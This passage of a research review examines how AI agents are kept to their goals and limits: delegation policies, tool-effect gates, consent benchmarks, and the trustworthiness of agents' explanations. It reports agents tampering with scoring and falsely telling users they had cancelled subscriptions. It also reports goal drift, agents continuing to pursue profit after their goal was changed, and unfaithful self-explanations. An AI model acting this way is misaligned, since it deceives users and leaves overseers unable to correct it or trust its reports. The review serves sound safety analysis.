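The agent can also learn without a user by trying actions in a simulator. This worked in the experiments, but designers still have to decide what counts as damage in the simulator and how much to penalise it. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that such exploration may be unsafe in the real world.

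Anand and Saisubramanian combine several kinds of feedback. Their robot groups similar situations together and asks more often about groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It chooses which type of feedback to request based on how well it has learned from each type before, how likely the user is to give it, and how much effort it takes. Approvals became considerably more useful when the robot combined them with corrections. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in one task and after them in another.

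The paper concludes that this approach reduces side effects without substantially affecting the task. But in the navigation test, the average cost of the task rose by more than a third, from about 36 to 49, and some users would surely notice that. The tests also used feedback that was simulated or came from existing recordings. Anand and Saisubramanian plan to test their assumptions with real users.

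An agent that learns what to avoid doesn't necessarily learn when to ask. None of the software agents trained in *Small agents should know what their tools do* learned to ask for clarification when a task was ambiguous.

### Changing the room instead of the robot

Users can sometimes prevent damage more easily by changing the room, which Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call environment shaping. The user picks the change with the largest net benefit. Suppose a rug covers ten squares of floor and dirtying it carries a penalty of 5. Their simulation deducts 0.4 per square for removing the rug, or 4 in total, which leaves a net benefit of 1. It deducts 0.2 per square for covering the rug with a protective sheet, or 2 in total, which leaves a net benefit of 3, so the user chooses the sheet.

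If the change keeps the robot from reaching its goal within its slack, the user undoes it and tries another. Many changes don't affect the robot's route. A robot whose states don't include rugs will push the box over a protected rug as before, but blocking off the rug forces it to find another way round.

In the box-pushing simulation, the simulated user could choose from 24 changes to the room. After at most five sample runs, the user found one that prevented all damage without altering the robot's route, even when the robot couldn't have avoided the rug. Learning from feedback did worse, but the comparison favoured changing the room. The robot's states didn't include the type of floor, and its slack was zero, so it ignored any feedback that would have lengthened its route. The results don't show which approach is better for a robot that can detect the rug and has time to go round it.

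Changing the environment has a clearer advantage when many agents share it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein simulated up to 300 cars driving over the same potholes. Filling a pothole helps every car that passes, without anyone having to supervise each car to teach it through feedback.

Many people say they would make such changes. In the household survey, 74% were willing to put down a protective sheet. Of these, 64% would pay $10 for the sheet if the manufacturer didn't supply it, which is about 48% of all respondents. In the driving survey, more than 92% were willing to install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed. This is weaker evidence that people are willing to change the environment, since the sensor changes how the car drives rather than the road.

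The approach also requires more work from users than a survey question suggests. They have to predict the robot's behavior from a few sample runs and may need to try several changes. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that a permanent change can interfere with later tasks or with other agents. For example, a sheet that protects the rug from a box might jam the wheels of a robot vacuum cleaner.

### When the answers can mislead

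Even the features that Zhang and colleagues call unknown are on the agent's list. They assume that the agent has a complete model of how its actions change each feature, and lacks only the user's opinion of those changes. If the list includes the rug and the vase but not the wall, the robot may scratch the wall on route C while following a plan it has classified as safe. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* points out more generally that a plan may have real side effects that an inaccurate model doesn't predict.

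Users can't be relied on to list every side effect that matters. According to *Expectation Alignment* (2024), people who specify what a robot should do may ignore situations they think are certain to happen or will never happen. For example, an owner who can't imagine a robot scraping along the wall won't mention the wall. Corrections and approvals can reveal such damage, but usually only after the robot has caused it, unless the user first reviews its actions in a simulation.

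The 2020 paper also assumes that users understand the features they are asked about. This is reasonable for a question such as "May I move this box?", especially when the user knows that the box contains glasses and the robot doesn't. "May I dirty the rug?" is harder, because the user may be thinking of dust while the robot is about to drag a muddy box across it. Zhang and colleagues note that designers could divide features more finely, for example by allowing boxes to move only a short distance, but this adds possible questions and requires much more planning.

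Yes-or-no answers about separate features also miss preferences about combinations. An owner might tolerate one mishap but not two, yet a robot that asked her about each one separately would conclude that it was allowed to cause both. Zhang and colleagues assume that the answers are independent, so the robot can't use an answer about one feature to infer anything about another. It therefore asks unnecessary questions when, for example, the same rule applies to every box in the room.

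Even a clear answer may be wrong or go out of date. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a plan that relies on two permissions has almost a 10% chance of relying on at least one mistake (1 − 0.95²). In Zhang and colleagues' method, a feature that the user has declared free stays free, even if she later replaces the old rug with an expensive one. Repeated side effects are another reason to ask again, since at least a third of survey respondents said that their trust might fall if side effects continued. Someone who accepts a splash on the wall today may not accept it after a hundred splashes. A designer could have permissions expire after a fixed time, or whenever the robot detects that the object has changed, but either would mean more questions.

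The person who answers may also not be the person who bears the damage. The effects in the surveys fell mainly on the respondents themselves, as owners or passengers, so the results give little evidence about whether people would tolerate a car that splashed somebody else. Zhang and colleagues leave robots with several users to future work. A cautious rule would treat a feature as free only if everyone affected agrees. If three housemates each had a 60% chance of accepting a dirty rug, independently of one another, all three would accept it only about 22% of the time, and the robot would often have to take the long route or give up.

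An agent can ask everyone affected in a shared flat, but not on a street. A car can't ask pedestrians whether they mind being splashed, and its passenger has no right to agree for them. Designers or regulators would therefore have to forbid splashing before the car asks its passenger about any side effects.

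## How goals, tool effects and authority are specified for language-model agents

A designer who forbids a car to splash pedestrians has to put the rule where it will constrain what the car does. This is fairly easy in a planner, which can discard every plan that breaks the rule. A language-model agent may have no such planner. Its model reads and produces text, including tool calls, which are requests for other programs to do things such as send an email or place an order. Developers can write the agent's rules in three places.

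### Prompts, tool descriptions and gates

Ordinary code can guarantee that an assistant never sends an email without the user's approval, but a prompt can't.

| Where the developer puts the rule | What happens when the model is about to send an email |
|---|---|
| In the prompt | The model has read "ask before sending" and usually asks |
| In the description of the email tool | The model has read that nobody can take back a sent email, and may treat this as a reason to ask |
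| In the software that carries out the calls | A program looks for a recorded approval and refuses the call if there is none |

The program in the last row acts as a gate regardless of what the model does. Prompts and tool descriptions only give the model information, which it may disregard. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested prompts that forbade cheating on a set of technical tasks, and the strictest prompt cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. A further weakness of tool descriptions is that the tool's supplier usually writes them. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets suppliers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* notes that these marks are advisory and that the standard includes a warning to developers not to rely on them for security.

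A monitor can enforce a rule only if it can recognise the events the rule refers to. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for rules such as "get authorisation before a high-value transaction". One component classifies which events count as authorisation, and another checks that events occur in the right order. If the first component wrongly classifies a vague "sounds good" as authorisation, the second will let the payment through even though it is working correctly.

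Someone also has to decide what the rules should be. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on building language-model agents and found that requirements received the least attention of the five development stages they examined. The safety studies they compare include detailed ways to enforce a given rule, but only one early method for deriving a rule.

### What a delegation policy contains

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, complain that teams bury decisions about an agent's authority in prompts, tool definitions and software settings. They propose that teams record these decisions in one document, an Agentic Delegation Policy, and then build the prompts, permissions and monitors from it. They argue that older notations such as KAOS cannot express tiers of permission or limits on memory.

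Before writing a policy, a team has to justify using an agent. Arora and colleagues give six criteria for deciding whether one is justified. Two of them are that the task's steps can't be specified in advance and that the team has stated how much the agent must improve on the current process. When they apply the criteria to a proposed code-review assistant, it fails four, so they recommend an ordinary prompted model instead.

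Their main example, a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge, passes all six. A coordinating agent directs three others, which check medications, deal with insurers and appointments, and draft the patient's instructions. To justify its complexity, the system would have to reduce delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patients. The policy has six parts:

| Part | Hospital example |
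|---|---|
| Purpose | The task is complete when the agents have resolved or escalated every medication discrepancy and a clinician has signed off |
| Authority | The agents may read charts on their own but may never sign a discharge order |
| Information and memory | The agents delete the patient's chart and notes from memory when the case closes, and keep only anonymised patterns |
| Coordination | If the medication and insurance agents produce conflicting results, a clinician decides |
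| Assurance | The system logs every access to patient data, and testers try to mislead it with instructions hidden in discharge notes |
| Evolution | A new model must pass tests of the limits on authority and the rules for escalation before it replaces the old one |

The purpose part also includes stop conditions. The discharge system gives up control if chart data is still missing after two hours, if a system it needs is unavailable, or if a clinician overrides it. Arora and colleagues argue that somebody has to decide explicitly whether an agent should keep trying, and they blame much runaway behaviour on the failure to do so. An agent with a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense would keep waiting, because a chart that is two hours late might still arrive, but a stop condition releases it from the goal anyway. Another rule in the example sends a conflict to a clinician "after N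 attempts", and the hospital would still have to choose N.

Authority has three tiers:

- **Autonomous.** The agents may read the chart, compare medication lists and look up schedules without asking.
- **Needs approval.** They may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician has to approve them.
- **Prohibited.** They may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to the patient or change a standing medication order, whoever tells them to.

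Software can enforce the last tier by giving the agents no tool for those actions. Arora and colleagues think current software can encode permission lists, memory limits and approval steps, but not yet the meaning of the agent's purpose.

The tiers classify single actions, but harm may come from a combination of them. An agent may need to read a patient's chart and to contact an insurer, yet doing one after the other could reveal a diagnosis the insurer doesn't need to know. Arora and colleagues classify this problem under coordination, where the policy can forbid certain combinations of tools and require a check before any action that changes something. To enforce a ban on combinations, the gate would have to keep track of what the agent has already read.

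The patient-discharge example seems to conflict with one of Arora and colleagues' own rules, which rules out agents for any task with irreversible or high-stakes actions. Discharging a patient is clearly high-stakes. Presumably the system passes because a person takes every final step, so the justification for using an agent depends on the agent staying within its limits. Arora and colleagues developed the scheme with advice from two experienced practitioners. Nobody has yet tested it in use, so there is no evidence that a hospital with such a policy would make fewer mistakes than one that relied on a careful prompt.

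### Classifying tools by their effects

An agent may have dozens of tools, and somebody has to decide which tier each belongs in. *Small agents should know what their tools do* suggests having developers declare what each tool does to the world and using those declarations to assign the tiers.

| Effect | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Calculates something and touches nothing | Work out the date of next Friday | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
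| Read | Looks at stored information without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that somebody can correct later | Move a meeting | Read the current information first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete a meeting, send an email, pay for an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Sending an email counts as destructive even though it deletes nothing, because the recipients may have read it. Each declaration also records whether the action is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Cancelling an order is idempotent, but sending an email is not.

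A sequence of calls is effect-safe if it meets three conditions:

1. The user confirmed a proposal before every destructive call.
2. The agent didn't repeat any write that isn't idempotent.
3. The agent read the relevant information before every write.

A program can check all three by replaying the calls against the declarations, so nobody has to judge each case by hand.

The researchers used such checks to test small open models of at most four billion parameters before and after training them on examples from a simulated office. The main model, Qwen3-4B, improved on all three tests after training.

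| Test | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks of the kinds used in training | 52.6% | 99.2% |
| Office tasks that included new kinds and irrelevant tools | 51.7% | 81.5% |
| An online shop whose tools the model had never seen | 74.4% | 82.6% |

The habit of asking first transferred much less well. On the harder office tasks, training reduced breaches of the three conditions from 0.15 per task to 0.004. In the shop, the model became better at shopping, but its payments, cancellations and refunds without confirmation rose from 7 to 24 over 547 tasks.

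The likely reason is that during training the model saw each tool's name, description and inputs, but not the declarations. It could therefore learn to ask before calling "delete event" without learning to ask before irreversible actions in general. The researchers then wrote the effects into the tool descriptions and varied the tool names in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. Another change, meant to teach the model to decline requests that no tool could fulfil, raised the number to 64.

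A gate would depend less on what the model had learned. If the shop's software had refused every destructive call that lacked a confirmation, it would have blocked all 24. The gate would still need accurate declarations, and the user would have to read what they were confirming. In the experiments, a scripted user confirmed every proposal it recognised, including proposals to act on the wrong item, and a real user in a hurry might do the same.

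The categories also don't reflect how much an effect matters. Moving a meeting counts only as a "write" because the agent can move it back, but by then a colleague may have cancelled a flight. Penalties on irreversible change have the same problem, since they would let a robot move an heirloom vase because the move can be undone.

### Asking for consent at the right time

An agent can satisfy a confirmation rule by asking about everything, but then the user has hardly delegated anything. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) therefore measures unnecessary questions as well as mistakes.

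In these tests, an agent books or buys something for a simulated user on a simulated website. It has 12 personal details about the user and a dated record of their preferences. Its standing instructions are to choose the cheapest option that meets the user's requirements, share only what the service needs, and ask before sharing two named details. In some cases it must also ask before spending more than a set amount. Liu created 192 situations, from booking a flight to applying for an apartment. Every situation has a basic version and nine variants with one change each, such as adding a sponsored listing or having the user change their mind.

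The agent succeeds only if it makes the right booking, shares nothing unnecessary, respects the rules on consent and spending, and reports truthfully. Liu counts a question as necessary when the user's preference is open, the service needs a detail that the user wants to approve, or the price is above the approval limit.

Across 17 models with publicly available weights, success rates ranged from 2% to 82%. A simple program with hand-written rules succeeded every time without asking an unnecessary question. Another program, which asked at every step, also succeeded every time but asked about two unnecessary questions per task. The more successful models tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, partly because the smallest models got stuck repeating themselves.

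Agents coped better with changes of mind than with indecision:

| What the agent learned about the user's wishes | Result |
|---|---|
| An old preference conflicted with a newer one | Agents broke the current requirement in 21% of runs, against 19% without the old note |
| The user was undecided and had asked the agent to check before booking | Agents asked in only 46% of runs |
| The user added a requirement partway through | Agents booked the right option in 54% of runs |

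In the last case, overall success was 10 points higher than in the basic version. Liu doesn't take this as evidence that the agents follow updates well, because the extra requirement left only one suitable option, which made the choice easier.

Liu then tried different prompts on two of the models. Telling them to ask when unsure raised success by 3 and 4 points, too little to rule out chance. A checklist of the conditions for success raised it by 9 and 5 points. Telling the models not to bother the user lowered success by 4 points on both.

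A filter that hid advertising, reviews and optional form fields from the agent reduced unnecessary disclosures from 8.8% of runs to 0.3% in one model and from 9.9% to 2.9% in the other. It had no effect on breaches of consent. In 22% of runs of the basic version, agents shared a detail without first asking the user for the required permission. The service nearly always needed that detail, so the filter did not hide the field.

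Checking outgoing data might work better than filtering incoming text. The user has named two details, so a program could hold back any form that contains either one until it finds a recorded consent. Liu didn't test this, but it would probably prevent most of these breaches. It couldn't settle an undecided preference, since a program can recognise a passport number more easily than an open question about what the user wants.

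One sentence in the instructions also made a large difference when agents had to cancel a subscription and the website offered a discount or a pause instead. When the user ruled out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 runs. Without that sentence, agents accepted one in 168 of 1,343 runs, and three models accounted for almost all of these. A person who says "please cancel" may think it obvious that the agent should refuse a discount, but for those models refusing wasn't part of the goal.

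The tests left out the leading closed models, and extended reasoning before acting was switched off for most of the models capable of it. Stronger agents may well do better.

### What users of web agents report

Liu's simulated user always answers correctly and never gets tired. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied real users in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*. They interviewed 14 people who had used agents that operate websites and apps, and analysed 221 Reddit posts.

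Some of the problems began with the goal. One interviewee asked for a spreadsheet and got a survey form. Others described agents that ordered too much when nobody had specified a quantity, or typed "example" into an address field because they had no address. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that besides stating a goal, users need a way to check how the agent has understood it. If the agent had first announced that it was about to create a survey, the user who wanted a spreadsheet could have corrected it at once.

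Other problems were side effects. One agent clicked the wrong button and stopped a long screen recording, losing all the footage, and another ordered two items without telling the user. Effect types would be hard to apply here because an agent that works through a screen may have a single tool for clicking, and a click can open a menu, stop a recording or pay for an order. The developer can't give "click" one effect, so a gate would have to work out what the button does.

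Interviewees also complained about repeated requests to verify or approve something, and some felt they might as well have done the task themselves. These complaints support Liu's decision to count unnecessary questions, but don't show how many are too many. The researchers searched for posts with words such as "mistake" and "fault", and 12 of the 14 interviewees were men, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of problem that occur than of how often they occur.

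### Goal drift

A gate can enforce an Avoid goal by blocking forbidden actions, but it can't enforce an Achieve goal, because it can't make the agent pursue it. Researchers have therefore tested whether agents keep to their goals over long tasks, and they call a gradual departure from the original goal "goal drift".

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt gave each agent one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. These goals conflicted in the simulation, so every purchase served only one of them. The agents then received news and emails, such as complaints from investors, that favoured the opposite goal, though none contained an instruction to change goals.

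Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing each run with one without such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its available money into the right companies without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2. All four models drifted to some extent. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

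Some agents were told to pursue the opposite goal for a while as a means to the main one, for example to make money first in order to cut emissions later. The longer this first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted from the main goal afterwards, and some failed to sell the investments they had bought during it. The means had started to work like an end, although nothing in the simulation had met any of Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping the original goal.

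A year later, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models. They calculated drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right companies − money in the wrong ones) / total budget

An agent that puts 70% of its budget into the right companies and 30% into the wrong ones scores 0.3. Apart from minor fluctuations, every newer model scored zero over 30 steps.

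The improvement was fragile. Menon and colleagues gave the newer models the record of a run in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted from its assigned goal, and had them continue it. Several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. This matters because agents often take over unfinished work from other agents, and a model that passes a test from a clean start may still continue another agent's mistake.

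In another test, agents had to return to maximising profits after a long phase of cutting emissions. Many recognised the change and put new money into the right companies, but kept their old investments. They resembled a robot that has stored a goal-to-do but no goal-to-be, because they took the right kind of action without bringing the whole portfolio into the required state.

Part of the problem was unclear wording. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included investments the fund already held. This clarification helped most other models only slightly or not at all. Obedience to higher-ranking instructions also did not predict resistance to drift. When a user's message directly contradicted the developer's prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the prompt more often than most models, yet it was among those that drifted after taking over.

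Agents sometimes keep pursuing a goal after being given a new one. Menon and colleagues edited the prompt partway through a run to change the goal from profit to low emissions, and two of the models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently kept pursuing profit. An owner who changes an agent's goal by editing its prompt therefore needs to check that its behaviour has changed too.

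An agent with low drift may still be pursuing a bad goal. In a second simulation, the agents ranked emergency-room patients and were instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Deaths in the queue and messages from the administration pushed them towards treating the sickest first. Most models recovered better here than in the investment test, but recovery meant that they went back to ranking patients by insurance, and many people would prefer an agent that kept treating the sickest first.

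Both simulations offered a choice between two clear goals. Menon and colleagues ran each investment test only ten times and each emergency-room test only five times. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to the latest agents.

### Cheating and false reports

An agent can also keep track of its goal but only pretend to meet it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

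The rates published by December 2026 differ greatly. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the rates for all the models below except Gemini 4 Neon, whose rate comes from Gray Swan's page.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
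| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates combine failures that need different remedies. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent completed the task but caused a side effect, which a gate on destructive calls could have prevented. An agent that tampers with the scoring hasn't done the task at all, and the person who set the task would need a measure of success that the agent can't alter. The averages also depend on the 25 scenarios, so a rate of 0.8% doesn't mean a user should expect one dishonest result in every 125 tasks.

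Some evidence also comes from real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions of agents writing software and found that the agents misrepresented their success in about 2%. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done weaker work on some tasks without telling anyone. In Liu's simulations, there were 440 runs in which the website put obstacles in the way and the agent failed to cancel, and in 184 of them the agent told the user that it had cancelled. A user who relied on that message would keep paying, so it is safer to have separate software check the account.

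## Whether explanations from goals and values help users trust an agent

A user can check the account to see whether an agent cancelled a subscription. If the agent accepted a discount instead, it is harder to find out why, because the user often has only the agent's explanation. An agent with explicit goals and preferences can build that explanation from its model and records. Researchers have tested whether such explanations make people trust an agent more, with mixed results.

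### Reading an explanation off a goal tree

*Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, starts from Bertram Malle's research on how people explain their actions. People mention what they wanted, what they believed, and what Malle calls valuings, which express a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome. The paper's belief-desire-intention agents explain their actions in the same terms, with valuings represented as preferences between options.

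In their example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it.

| Source | Condition | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Bad | Free |
| Ann's office | Ann is in | Good | Free |
| Shop | The agent has money | Very good | High |

Suppose Ann is out, and the agent has money and a staff card of its own. It could also borrow a colleague's card. It fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets a bad coffee. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how a program can work out why the agent fetched its card:

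1. It moves up the tree from the action to the goal that the action served, which was to get coffee from the kitchen. It skips the broader goal of getting coffee, because that is less informative.
2. It collects the beliefs that made this course possible or ruled out another. The agent believed that it had a card, that the kitchen was therefore an option, and that Ann wasn't in her office.
3. It looks for options that were open but not taken, and reports that the agent preferred the ones it took. The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and the kitchen to the shop.

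If the designers have recorded the quality, cost and distance of each option, the program can also explain the preference, for example by stating that the kitchen was cheaper and closer than the shop.

This answer contains six reasons, which is a lot for a simple decision about getting coffee. Winikoff shortens it by having the user name an alternative. If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the program leaves out most of what isn't relevant to that choice, and only two reasons remain, that the agent had a card and that it preferred to use its own. In tests on 1,000 random trees, these contrastive answers stayed about the same length on average once the full answers had more than ten reasons.

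The same procedure would work for an owner who asks why the box-moving robot went over the rug. The answer would be that the robot wanted the box at the far wall, believed route A was open, and preferred that route because it was the shortest. Since the answer doesn't mention the rug, the owner can tell that it probably played no part in the decision.

### What people preferred, and whether they trusted the agent more

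Winikoff and his co-authors have tested such explanations in three surveys.

| Scenario | Participants | What the survey compared | Did it measure trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting coffee | 109 | Five explanations | No, only preferences |
| A phone assistant buys a bus ticket | 74 in the analysis of trust | Five explanations | Once per person, not for each explanation |
| A pancake robot and a rescue drone | 104 | Full, contrastive or no explanation | Yes, for each group |

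In the coffee survey, participants ranked two kinds of explanation highest. One combined a preference with a belief, for example that this was the best coffee available and that the agent had no money. The other made a concrete comparison, for example that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. Participants gave a lower ranking to an explanation that stated only the goal and the belief that enabled the action.

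In the second survey, described in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023), participants imagined that a phone assistant called SAM had just bought them a bus ticket home, although they usually walked or cycled. The longest explanation had five parts: no bicycle was available; there was money for the bus; the bus was faster than walking, and SAM believed speed mattered most to the user; the bus required a ticket; and SAM wanted the user to be able to catch the bus.

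Participants rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each version was, and then ranked all five. Including a preference multiplied the odds that people would favour an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for a belief and 1.7 for a goal. The favourite explanation contained preferences and beliefs but no goal. Users may want the preference stated because someone who would rather have the exercise can then see at once what SAM got wrong.

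The survey provides little evidence about trust. Participants rated a single statement, that they trusted SAM because it could give them a relevant explanation. Their answers can't show which explanation they trusted most, and the statement already gave the explanation as the reason for their trust.

The 2026 experiment is a better test because one group received no explanation. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones for both the pancake robot and the drone, but neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, 3.33 and 3.5 with none, and between 3 and 3.2 with full ones. With about 35 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

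In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. Yet when participants saw both kinds of explanation side by side, they preferred the full one in those two scenarios. People's preferences among explanations are therefore a poor guide to which ones make them trust an agent, which weakens the two earlier surveys as evidence about trust.

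Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations lower trust, but a short one can omit what the user wants to know. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot turned the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, and left out that the pancake was ready to turn. That wouldn't help someone who wondered why the robot turned it just then.

Research on other kinds of AI has also found modest effects. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mostly of systems that don't generate text or images, and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Explainability would therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations of what would have changed a system's decision. Explanations that gave a single alternative value had no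 significant effect on how much people relied on the system, while those that gave a range of values increased reliance except when researchers hid key information from participants.

### When more trust does harm

Even a large increase in trust is good only if users' trust becomes better calibrated. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) use "misuse" to mean inappropriate reliance on automation and "disuse" to mean the rejection of useful automation.

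In a hypothetical example, an explanation raises the acceptance rate of an agent's recommendations by 20 percentage points, whether they are right or wrong. If 90 out of 100 recommendations are right, people accept 18 more right ones and two more wrong ones. If only 30 are right, people accept six more right ones and 14 more wrong ones. The explanation is equally persuasive in both cases, but it mostly does harm when the agent is usually wrong.

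Winikoff's robot and drone behaved correctly, so more trust in them was appropriate. The experiment doesn't show how the same kind of explanation would affect trust in a faulty robot.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations of answers that were wrong half the time. They divided high-school graduates into five groups of 25. Each person judged whether an AI's answers to eight science and mathematics problems were correct, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The problems were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve. The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracy rates.

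| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. Both kinds of explanation raised acceptance of correct answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones, and people who saw no explanation were the worst at telling the two apart. People who saw arguments both for and against an answer accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, but that was still nearly half. Each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so chance could account for the differences in the last column.

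Larger experiments have also found over-reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises one in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when sources were cited or when the explanation had visible inconsistencies. In another experiment, with 400 people, researchers tried three remedies, including a permanent disclaimer and highlighting the words for which the model's uncertainty was high. Each reduced over-reliance in some settings, but they generally failed to make people's reliance more appropriate.

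*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not measurably change how often they overrode wrong advice. According to the paper, this should not be treated as evidence that people could tell good advice from bad.

Explanations sometimes help people catch mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI's help. A language model's explanations raised agreement with its correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and recovery from its wrong answers from 27.5% to 47.5%. This may be because readers can check a logical argument step by step, whereas the people in Palod and colleagues' study couldn't check the physics. If so, explanations from goals and beliefs should help most when they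 include something the user can verify, such as whether Ann is in her office.

### Recorded causes and plausible accounts

Checking an agent's stated reason is worthwhile only if the agent acted on that reason. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the system reached its decision. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) points out that an explanation can sound reasonable without being faithful.

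A program that selects plans from a store of goals can record its reasons as it acts. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues build explanations from a time-stamped log of the agent's beliefs, plans and actions. If a user asks a cleaning robot why it picked up some rubbish, the robot can reply that at that moment it believed there was rubbish at its location, wanted to take it to the bin, and preferred this to exploring further. The time stamps help separate occasions when the robot did the same thing for different reasons. If a user asks about an action that isn't in the log, the robot replies that it didn't do it.

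Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* uses a log to find the event that ruled out an alternative. In their example, a household robot orders beer online, and its owner asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. The program compares the conditions of the two plans and finds that only the rejected plan required beer in the fridge. It then searches backwards through the log for the event that made this condition false, and finds the moment when the robot stopped believing there was beer there. If a bottle was hidden behind the milk, the explanation is still faithful, because the robot did act on that belief. In that case, the owner can see that the robot's perception was at fault, not its goal.

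These explanations are only as complete as the log. *AgentSpeaX* ignores internal actions whose conditions and effects nobody has described, so it could miss a cause among them.

A language model has no comparable record of its reasons. When a user asks why it did something, the model generates more text, which may not describe what influenced its decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by adding a detail to the model's input. A faithful explanation mentions the detail if and only if it changed the decision. The paper also uses this test as a training reward to make a model's explanations more faithful.

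Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models make decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had five other models predict each one's decision on a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. They calculate

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

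If accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, for example, the explanation has removed a fifth of the errors, a gain of 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations were also more useful than those written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that they contain some self-knowledge.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so the men died both times. A user who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive on again.

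These tests involved single decisions by models from 2025, and agents that act over many steps may explain themselves less faithfully. *TriEx* (2026) found that language-model agents playing a card game gave mostly faithful explanations before the first shared cards appeared. Later in the game, many more explanations contradicted the agent's action, gave implausible reasons or left out beliefs that mattered. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) found relatively weak faithfulness in models' explanations of their judgments about whether two database records described the same thing. The studies define unfaithfulness differently, so their results can't be combined into a single rate.

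Many agents combine a language model with ordinary software, as in Nowaczyk's design, and their users may receive explanations from both. The software's log can show the actual reason it blocked a payment, such as a missing approval, but not why the model proposed the payment. A designer could display the log and the model's account separately, so that users don't give the model's account the same weight as the log.

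### Verification and recourse

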